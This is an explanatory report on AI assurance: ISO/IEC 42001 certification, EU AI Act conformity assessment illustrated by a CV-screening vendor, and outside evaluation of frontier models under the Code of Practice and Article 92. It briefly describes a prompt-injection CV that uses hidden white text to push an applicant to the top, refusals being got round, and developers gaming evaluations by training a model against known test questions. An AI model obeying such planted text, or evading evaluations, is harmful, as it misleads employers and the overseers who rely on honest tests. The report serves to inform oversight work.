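A vendor that updates its software every week releases about 150 versions in the life of one certificate, and an outside laboratory cannot test each version before the next appears. An auditor of procedures can still check whether the vendor tests each version, who can stop a release, and what happened the last time someone tried to stop one. A buyer may therefore learn more from how the company manages its releases than from a test report on a version released months ago.

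The method is also repeatable. Competent auditors who sample the same files should reach similar conclusions about whether a test took place, whereas laboratories could reasonably disagree about how to measure "suitable for nursing". The standard is the same in every country, and accreditation bodies recognise one another's work under international arrangements. A vendor in Dublin can therefore show one certificate to customers in Singapore and Toronto instead of answering a different questionnaire for each. For a hospital group with no AI specialists, the certificate is probably a better basis for a decision than the vendor's brochure.

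An outside auditor also makes it easier for the vendor's own tester to insist on a test. When a manager wants to skip one, the payroll engineer can point out that the auditor may ask for it in March.

Companies use the certificate for very different things, and its scope matters more than the fact of having one. BSI had certified KPMG Australia, part of an accounting and consulting network, by July 2025. The certificate Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. All three companies were first certified before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, though their later surveillance audits can take account of it. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, so a certificate covering the service should not be read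 as a test result for each model.

### Whether certification changes performance

The argument for certifying procedures depends on the premise that better procedures lead to better outcomes, which Kim and colleagues accepted without trying to prove. Older management-system standards provide some evidence for this premise.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with those that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings than the surviving non-adopters. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not.

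Matching removes some, but not all, of the difference between firms that seek a certificate and firms that don't. For example, an ambitious manager might both apply for ISO 9001 and find new customers. Some of the extra sales may also have come from the certificate itself, because many buyers demand one. In that case, sales growth would show that certification is good for business, but not whether the products improved. The injury figures are closer to the outcomes that matter for AI, and the effect on injuries was small.

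In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. They found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, complied better with the Clean Air Act. Their statistical model allowed for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek certification. This result is more encouraging because the compliance data came from government records, not from the plants themselves. But the law had already defined a violation and public inspectors were already looking for it, so certified plants had an external target to manage towards.

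The vendor has much less of one. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and a comparable study would need several years of outcomes from certified and uncertified companies, such as how well their customers' new nurses performed. On the existing evidence, a hospital can reasonably treat the certificate as a sign that the vendor is organised, but it would be rash to infer anything from it about the size of the age gap.

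### Why the certificate does not show compliance with the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only when the Official Journal of the EU publishes a reference to the standard, as the European Commission stated in its request for AI standards. According to the Commission, it asks the European standards organisations for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the reference. ISO/IEC 42001 was not developed in response to such a request. It gained a European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001, in 2026, but that does not create the presumption either.

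ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act also differ in substance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets its own AI objectives, and "risk" means the effect of uncertainty, good or bad. The Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of people affected by a product, whatever the company's objectives are. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that meets the Act's own specifications, and the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard for that requirement.

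CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (prEN 18286, draft of October 2025) defines quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. The definition excludes customer satisfaction, which counts towards quality in ISO 9001. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will recognise much of the structure, and a table shows which clauses correspond. The section on handling nonconformities is largely the same in both documents.

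The draft sets stricter requirements for testing, however. For each AI system, the provider must write test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for accepting the results. The tests must be reproducible and suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The provider must complete validation before the system goes on the market, then continue validating it at a frequency the provider sets. In an example about recruitment software, the draft calls it essential to consult workers and their representatives about which effects to investigate. The CV-screening vendor would have to set a limit for the age gap, but could still choose that limit itself.

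CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first harmonised standard written for the AI Act.

A provider that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption without needing a certificate, and one that prefers another method may use it and prove compliance in some other way. In the 2025 draft, the presumption extends to the Act's rules on quality management, to post-market monitoring and to one sentence on technical documentation. It does not extend to whether a system is accurate. CEN and CENELEC planned other standards for the requirements on the product:

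| Standard, as numbered in the 2025 draft | Subject |
|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias, and the quality and governance of datasets |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Methods for evaluating language-processing systems |

The standards on bias and accuracy matter most for the hospital because they concern the ranking itself. The standards have taken time to write, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft of prEN 18228, went to national members for comment only in May 2026.

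The development of these standards has also been hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her inquiry also covered how inclusive the process was. Older job applicants, for example, have an interest in how a technical committee defines bias, but few are likely to be members of it.

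## Self-assessment under public inspection: the EU rules for high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, the CV-screening vendor has to assess its software before selling it, and public authorities can inspect it afterwards. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the main duties for hiring software to 2 December 2027. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes marked up in the text of the Act.

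### Before the sale

The vendor first has to work out whether its product is high-risk. Annex III to the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, which covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A provider can argue that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a common format. That argument fails if the system profiles people, which means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data, as the vendor's ranking does with every applicant.

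Article 9, on risk management, requires the vendor to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below 70 points without opening a CV. The vendor must reduce these risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before the sale, against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. The Act sets no threshold for hiring software, so the vendor still chooses its own limit for the age gap, but an authority can later decide that the limit was unsuitable.

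Under Article 15, a system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and the vendor must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The hospital therefore gets a figure for the product itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not contain. It should check what the figure measures, because the vendor chooses the metric. An accuracy of 92% could mean agreement with experienced ward managers or with past recruiters, whose habits may have been part of the problem. The security requirement also covers inputs designed to mislead a model, such as a CV with an instruction in white text to rank the applicant first.

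Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for testing and validation before, during and after development. EN 18286 is the harmonised standard for this requirement. A vendor with forty employees may comply with parts of Article 17 in a simplified way if it has no partner or linked companies. It may also use a shorter form for its technical documentation.

The vendor can test its language model only as a black box, so it depends on the developer for anything more. Under Article 25, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added AI models to the list of supplies this duty covers and made breaches punishable by fines. A small customer of a very large developer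 now has a legal argument for better terms, although the two still have to negotiate how much access is enough.

Tests for bias also need data about applicants. Age is ordinary personal data, but EU law protects data on health or ethnic origin more strictly. A provider may use this protected data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. An outside tester would therefore probably have to work with invented CVs or gather its own data. The Omnibus extended the permission to deployers, so the hospital could run such a test on its own applicants.

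### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Article 43 contains several routes, and the type of system determines which one a provider follows.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before the sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and the other Annex III areas apart from biometrics | The provider, under Annex VI |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
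| Other biometric systems | A notified body, under Annex VII |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever the rules for that product require |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the law firm's copy of the original article, shows that self-assessment is compulsory for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The Omnibus did not change that paragraph. The CV-screening vendor cannot obtain an official certificate, because notified bodies are designated for particular types of system, and the new list of types includes regulated products and biometrics but not hiring software. The vendor can still hire a consultancy to test the ranking, but the consultancy's report would have no special legal status.

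Annex VI calls the self-assessment "internal control". It consists of three checks:

1. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the software meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the software, and the way it plans to monitor it, match the documentation.

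The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years.

Nobody outside the company takes part, and the vendor does not have to use a separate person inside it. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that the Act prescribes no particular internal governance, although the quality management system should set out who is responsible for what. One of the five people who built the scoring formula could test it, examine the documentation and prepare the declaration. This would not satisfy MEASURE 1.3 of the NIST framework, which excludes front-line developers, so the voluntary American framework is stricter than the binding European law on separating checkers from builders.

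### What a notified body may demand

A company that sells software for identifying people in a crowd by their faces may need a notified body. It can generally choose any body designated for that type of system. If the customer will be a police, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. According to DATUREX's *Recital 126*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, notified bodies must be independent, competent and free of conflicts of interest.

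Under Annex VII, the notified body first examines the company's procedures and documents. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It may ask for more evidence or require the company to run further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It may make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means.

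Annex VII therefore treats black-box testing by an outsider as a normal option and white-box access as a last resort. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the company periodically and may test the system again. Certificates last at most four years for biometric systems and five years for AI in regulated products, unless the notified body renews them after a reassessment.

The assessment of a medical device that uses AI to read X-rays follows the procedure for medical devices and also covers the Act's requirements. Under the Omnibus, the assessor must also examine the quality management system. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option after adding AI, but only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements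 for high-risk systems. If neither covers bias and accuracy, for example, the manufacturer cannot assess its own product.

### Monitoring by the vendor and the hospital

After the sale, Article 72 requires the vendor to run a post-market monitoring system based on a written plan. The vendor must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to evaluate whether the software still complies. This monitoring includes interactions with other AI systems where relevant, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*, an official page with the amended text. For instance, if applicants start to write their CVs with one language model and the vendor ranks them with another, the vendor might check whether its model ranks CVs written in its own style higher.

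artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, includes the lawmakers' explanation that monitoring matters especially for systems that continue to learn after the sale. It matters about as much for a vendor whose supplier changes the model underneath the product.

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the ranking, and monitor how the software works. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the authority and suspend use. A public hospital must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the software.

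These rules do not clearly require the hospital to send the vendor its nurses' performance reviews. The vendor must analyse relevant data that deployers "may" provide or that it can find elsewhere, and a hospital could have good privacy reasons for refusing. A vendor that wants to know whether high scorers became good nurses should put the exchange of data in the contract. The hospital could also run its own checks, such as having a second recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked CVs, though Article 26 does not specifically require this.

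### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which is the category most relevant to hiring. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than these deadlines, which run from the day it learns of the incident:

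- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The law firm Jones Walker (2025) describes the same range of 2 to 15 days. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

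These rules suit a crash or a power cut better than a biased ranking. Suppose the vendor discovers the 15% gap between older and younger applicants in March. EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, but an employer can sometimes justify a difference in treatment. The vendor has to decide whether the gap is unlawful before it knows whether it has a serious incident to report, and it has an interest in concluding that the gap is lawful.

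If it does report, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, another law firm's copy of the original text. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The draft presents incident reports partly as a way for authorities to take corrective measures in time (European Commission, 2025). That depends on providers recognising incidents, and an applicant whom the software ranks last is unlikely to know enough to complain.

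### When the vendor has to assess the software again

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

Suppose the developer updates the language model and the age gap rises from 4% to 15%. If the vendor's first assessment did not cover model updates, this is probably a substantial modification. If the vendor described in advance how it would test each update and which results it would accept, an update within those limits would not need a new assessment. The definition therefore gives vendors a reason to plan ahead, but also to describe their plans broadly.

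If the instructions limit the software to nursing posts, the hospital would breach them by using it to rank accountants. If it also reconfigured the system for accountants, it could become a provider itself and have to carry out a conformity assessment. It is less clear whether uploading accountants' CVs without reconfiguring the system would count as changing it.

### What public authorities can inspect

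Market surveillance authorities have more access to the vendor's material than its customers do. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can also demand source code, but only on two conditions, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system complies, and the authority must have exhausted other tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

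For the CV-screening software, the source code would include the scoring formula and probably the instructions to the language model, but not the model's weights, which the vendor does not have. The model's developer is subject to separate rules, including Articles 55 and 92 on model evaluation.

Inspectors can test a product themselves without relying on the vendor's files. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets them acquire it under a cover identity, examine it and reverse-engineer it, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely. For example, an inspector could open an account as a fictitious clinic and run a paired-CV test for age bias. The vendor could not prepare for the test because the inspector would look like an ordinary customer.

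A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, can also make a reasoned request for technical testing under Article 77 if the documents are not enough to show whether an infringement occurred. The market surveillance authority then organises the testing and closely involves that body. The Omnibus routes the body's requests for documents through the market surveillance authority but does not change the testing provision.

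An authority that finds a breach can order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the software, usually within 15 working days. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a vendor with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000.

Financial supervisors, rather than a general product authority, oversee AI that is directly connected with regulated financial services (Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke, 2024, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*). They would normally supervise a bank's credit-scoring system. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore supervise a CV-ranking tool sold by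 the developer of the language model. It can order access to such a system and appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it.

Most of the steps in the Act produce records, and only a few can lead to a test by someone other than the provider.

| Step | What it mainly produces | Does someone other than the provider test the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under Articles 9 and 15 | The provider's test results | No, although the vendor tests the developer's model as a black box |
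| Internal control under Annex VI | A declaration and supporting documents | No |
| Assessment under Annex VII | A certificate | Yes, if the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body |
| The hospital's monitoring | Logs and reports of problems | Not necessarily |
| The vendor's post-market monitoring | A plan and an analysis of performance data | No |
| A serious-incident report | A report and the provider's investigation | Only if an authority decides to test |
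| Market surveillance | An inspection file, sometimes an order | Possibly, at the authority's discretion |
| A request from an equality body | Evidence of whether an infringement occurred | Yes, if the documents are insufficient |

Hiring software gets an outside test only if an authority or a customer decides on one after the product is on the market. The vendor could sell the software for years without one if nobody complains and no inspector selects it.

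### The case for self-assessment

Lawmakers gave their main reason in recital 125 of the Act. They considered third-party assessment important for high-risk AI in general, but wanted to limit it "at least in an initial phase" because of professional certifiers' experience at the time and the different nature of the risks. Certifiers knew how to test lifts and medical devices, but few had ever assessed whether a ranking of job applicants was fair. A certificate from an inexperienced body could have reassured customers while giving them little information.

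The approach also follows older EU product law. In Decision 768/2008, the template for much of that law, lawmakers reasoned that a manufacturer is best placed to carry out the whole assessment because it knows its design and production process in detail. This argument, like the one for internal checkers under the NIST framework, is weaker for a vendor that did not build its language model.

Proportionality also favours self-assessment. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would have no obligations under it, but the rest include products from many small companies. A vendor that had to wait months for a notified body after every substantial modification might delay useful corrections. With self-assessment, the vendor can fix the age gap, repeat the assessment and release the new version in the same week.

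Article 43 allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring software and the other Annex III areas without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### The case for an outside assessment

In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to make third-party assessment before sale, rather than self-assessment, the general rule for high-risk AI. They argued that the risks of these systems were not yet fully understood and that outside assessment would increase legal certainty and confidence.

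The vendor's position strongly supports this view. The vendor chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and earns money if the product passes. Public inspection deters vendors only if it is reasonably likely, and the people with most reason to complain cannot see the scores. Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed, because nobody outside the company checks the test before the software starts to affect applicants.

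An outside assessor could submit paired CVs and measure the age gap in a few days, without the model's weights or any personnel records. Before the sale, however, a notified body would know no more than the vendor about how the hospital's future nurses will perform. The argument for an outside check is therefore much stronger for discrimination than for the claim that high scorers make good nurses. Notified bodies have also missed serious faults in other industries. Lawmakers could have required a limited test, such as the paired CVs, without sending the whole product to a notified body.

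### The shortage of notified bodies

Experience since 2024 supports the lawmakers' concern about capacity. In its 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission reported delays in designating both national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* describes member states that were late to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies for medical AI. Published accounts give no reliable total of the bodies designated so far, but the Commission's NANDO database is the official list.

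The Omnibus is meant to speed up the process. A body that assesses medical devices or other regulated products can make a single application under both the product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for it. Existing bodies that meet certain independence and competence conditions may assess the AI in those products for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. Each designation will state which technologies the body is competent to assess, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging types such as agents.

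The shortage of outside assessors may also weaken the public inspections that are meant to check self-assessment. If assessors are scarce because Europe lacks people who can test AI, the authorities that inspect products after sale will have to recruit from the same small group. Member states were also late in setting up these authorities.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed, and what applies now

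Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III systems, including hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Secondary sources disagree about when the monitoring and incident-reporting duties apply. Digital Policy Alert lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the obligations on Annex III systems and mentions no exception for monitoring. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates apply only to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3.

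The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal website, confirms that Digital Policy Alert's narrower reading is formally correct. The postponed sections contain Articles 6 to 27. Article 43 on conformity assessment and Articles 72 to 74 on monitoring, incidents and surveillance are elsewhere in the Act, so they kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

On the most natural reading, a hiring vendor has no enforceable duty to monitor or report under Articles 72 and 73 before 2 December 2027. Those articles concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, does not apply until then. The requirements against which the vendor would monitor its software have been postponed too. Lawmakers also amended Article 111 so that the Act's duties on high-risk systems apply to a system already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.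 They did not state outright that the monitoring and reporting duties are postponed, so a cautious vendor might start its incident log now.

The Omnibus also made the monitoring plan more flexible. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, instead of adopting a binding one as originally required. Lawmakers wanted companies to be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that providers still need a monitoring system and a plan. Market surveillance authorities may find it harder to compare vendors whose plans look different.

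The exemption for existing systems may matter more to applicants than the new dates. If the vendor sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays essentially the same. The Act's recitals equate a significant change in design with a substantial modification, so the vendor may well lose the exemption if it replaces its language model. It would keep the exemption if it left an old formula unchanged, even if that formula is the part that disadvantages older nurses. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and these could include the vendor's software if the hospital group is a public body.

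## Outside evaluation of the most capable models: EU duties and US commitments

The language model inside the CV-screening software is subject to separate rules under the EU AI Act. Its developer must evaluate it, and a developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must usually also let outsiders evaluate it. The European Commission can also appoint experts to examine the model. In the United States, six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

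### The duty in Article 55

The fullest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others with a similar impact. Under Article 55, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
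- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that run it against attack

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027.

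Article 55 does not specify who must carry out the evaluation. Recital 114, one of the Act's explanatory notes, mentions both internal testing and independent external testing. A developer that read only the Act could reasonably conclude that evaluation by its own staff was enough.

### When the Code requires outsiders

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and what levels it will accept. Before putting a model on the market, it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

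The developer defines "acceptable" itself, much as organisations do under the NIST framework. Unlike them, it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its own framework within five business days of confirming it.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the chapter requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities inside the company, including risk assurance by internal checkers. Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to assess the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

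The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. Developers show this by comparing benchmark results and checking that the two models are similar, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, but a new flagship model that outperforms all its predecessors should not qualify.

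The second exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer might find nobody because it offered a low fee and an impossible deadline. However, it would have to justify using the exception in the model report it sends to the AI Office, which could then ask about the fee.

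### What outside evaluators can see

The evaluators need technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. In return they get adequate access to the model, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies. The Code's examples of such access go well beyond a chat window:

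- the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text
- gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output
- logits, the raw scores it assigns to possible next words
- its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer
- the version with the fewest safety measures

The last item matters a great deal for dangerous knowledge, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain the information needed to culture them. An evaluator who can test only the public version mostly measures how well the model refuses, and someone may later find a way around the refusals.

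The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse test runs without the evaluators' permission. But the kinds of access the Code lists are only examples, so a developer can argue that less access is adequate for a particular risk. Outside evaluators have often had to work with limited access.

The CV-screening vendor learns little about its own product from any of this. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But an evaluator testing whether the model helps with nerve agents will not discover that the vendor's software ranks older nurses too low, so the vendor still has to test for that itself.

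### After release

Signatories continue to assess a model after they put it on the market. They run lighter tests at points they define in advance, such as a set date or an increase in the number of users, and repeat the full assessment under certain conditions. At least once a year, they review whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it.

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers post-market monitoring. Developers can collect complaints, pay people who report faults, or watch public forums for signs of misuse. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. METR (2025), a nonprofit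 evaluator, lists independent external evaluators under post-market monitoring in a sample framework that anyone may reuse.

Signatories to the Code may not retaliate against researchers for their tests or findings if the researchers follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. A signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. For example, if a university group found that a model helps beginners write malicious software, the developer would normally have at most about six weeks to fix the problem before the group could publish.

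These evaluators have more freedom than those who test a model before release, because the developer does not commission their work. They also start later, when people are using the model.

### Who signed, and what follows for the others

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the Commission's list as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

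A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has adequate means of doing so. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission warned that it might send non-signatories more requests for information and for access to their models, because it would know less about how they comply. Signatories can still face enforcement, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

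It is unclear whether a provider that has not signed the Code must use outside evaluators. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a lobbying paper on a draft of the Code filed in the German parliament's register, argued that the Act permits either internal or external testing and that outside assessment should therefore be voluntary. The AI Office's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, however, describes outside evaluators as a key element in assessing systemic risk and cites Article 55(1)(b) of the Act as well as the Code.

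No court has decided the point, but the lobbyists have the stronger argument on the wording, because Article 55(1)(b) does not mention evaluators. But the duty is to assess risks adequately, and if most competitors use outside evaluators, a company that relies only on its own staff will find it harder to show that its assessment is as good as theirs.

### The Commission's own evaluations

The AI Office's power to evaluate models under Article 92 does not depend on the Code. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also discuss the developer's internal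 tests and safeguards with the developer before requesting access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission can request access to a model. Each request must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. The Commission can ask for an API (the interface through which customers' software sends text to a model), source code, the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, or the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. Access may include everything the developer's employees get, and the developer must remove technical constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation.

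The Commission could ask for a model's parameters at the start of an evaluation if it had a good reason, because it only has to choose access that is appropriate to the evaluation's aims. A notified body can request them only as a last resort.

The Commission can also require the developer to disable logs that would record what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the work. For example, its experts might write 300 questions to test whether a model can help someone culture a dangerous virus. If the developer could read the questions in its logs, it could train the next version to refuse them, and the model might still answer similar ones. The experts would then have to write a new test.

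### Hired evaluators and appointed experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally selects them after an open call, and it may use the call to create a standing list and later pick experts from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or select experts under the EU's procurement rules.

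Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a company that develops AI. It also reviews the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the developer concerned or any other over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The developer can object with reasons but cannot veto the choice.

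The Commission only has to take these contracts into account. An organisation that tested a model for OpenAI in June could still examine one for the Commission in November, if the Commission decided that the earlier work did not compromise the organisation's independence.

| | Evaluator hired by the developer | Expert appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | The Commission |
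| When the work happens | Normally before release | When the Commission lacks information about compliance or investigates a risk |
| Access | What the two sides agree is adequate | What the Commission specifies, including employee-level access |
| Records of the tests | The developer needs the evaluator's permission to store or analyse them | The Commission can have logging disabled |
| If the developer withholds access | The evaluator can refuse the job, or object publicly if its contract allows | The Commission can impose a fine |

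Hired evaluators will probably conduct most evaluations, because the Code requires them for major new models and the Commission can examine only a few. They can also find problems before release, when they are easiest to fix. Appointed experts are better placed to evaluate a model when a developer and its hired evaluator disagree, or when the Commission suspects that the developer chose a lenient evaluator. The prospect of an official evaluation also gives developers some reason to hire a thorough outside evaluator.

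### Scoring the evaluators

The Code requires evaluators to be qualified and independent but includes no numerical scale for judging either, and the AI Office is developing one. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to a workshop, and the AI Office selected 20 organisations with experience in evaluating models or in AI governance. At the workshop on 15 July, experts from 19 of them discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence.

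According to its workshop report of 21 October 2026, the AI Office wants evaluators to know the subject, such as virology or computer security, to have the skills to test a model, and to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants generally welcomed the proposal but suggested clarifying some points, including how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office may still change its views.

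Financial independence is especially hard to score. A two-person laboratory that earns 80% of its income from one developer depends on that developer more than a large consultancy with the same contract does, but those two people might also know the most about the risk. A single score for expertise and independence would let strength in one offset weakness in the other, whereas separate scores would let the AI Office see weaknesses in both. The proposal covers only evaluators hired by developers. Experts appointed by the Commission must meet separate criteria.

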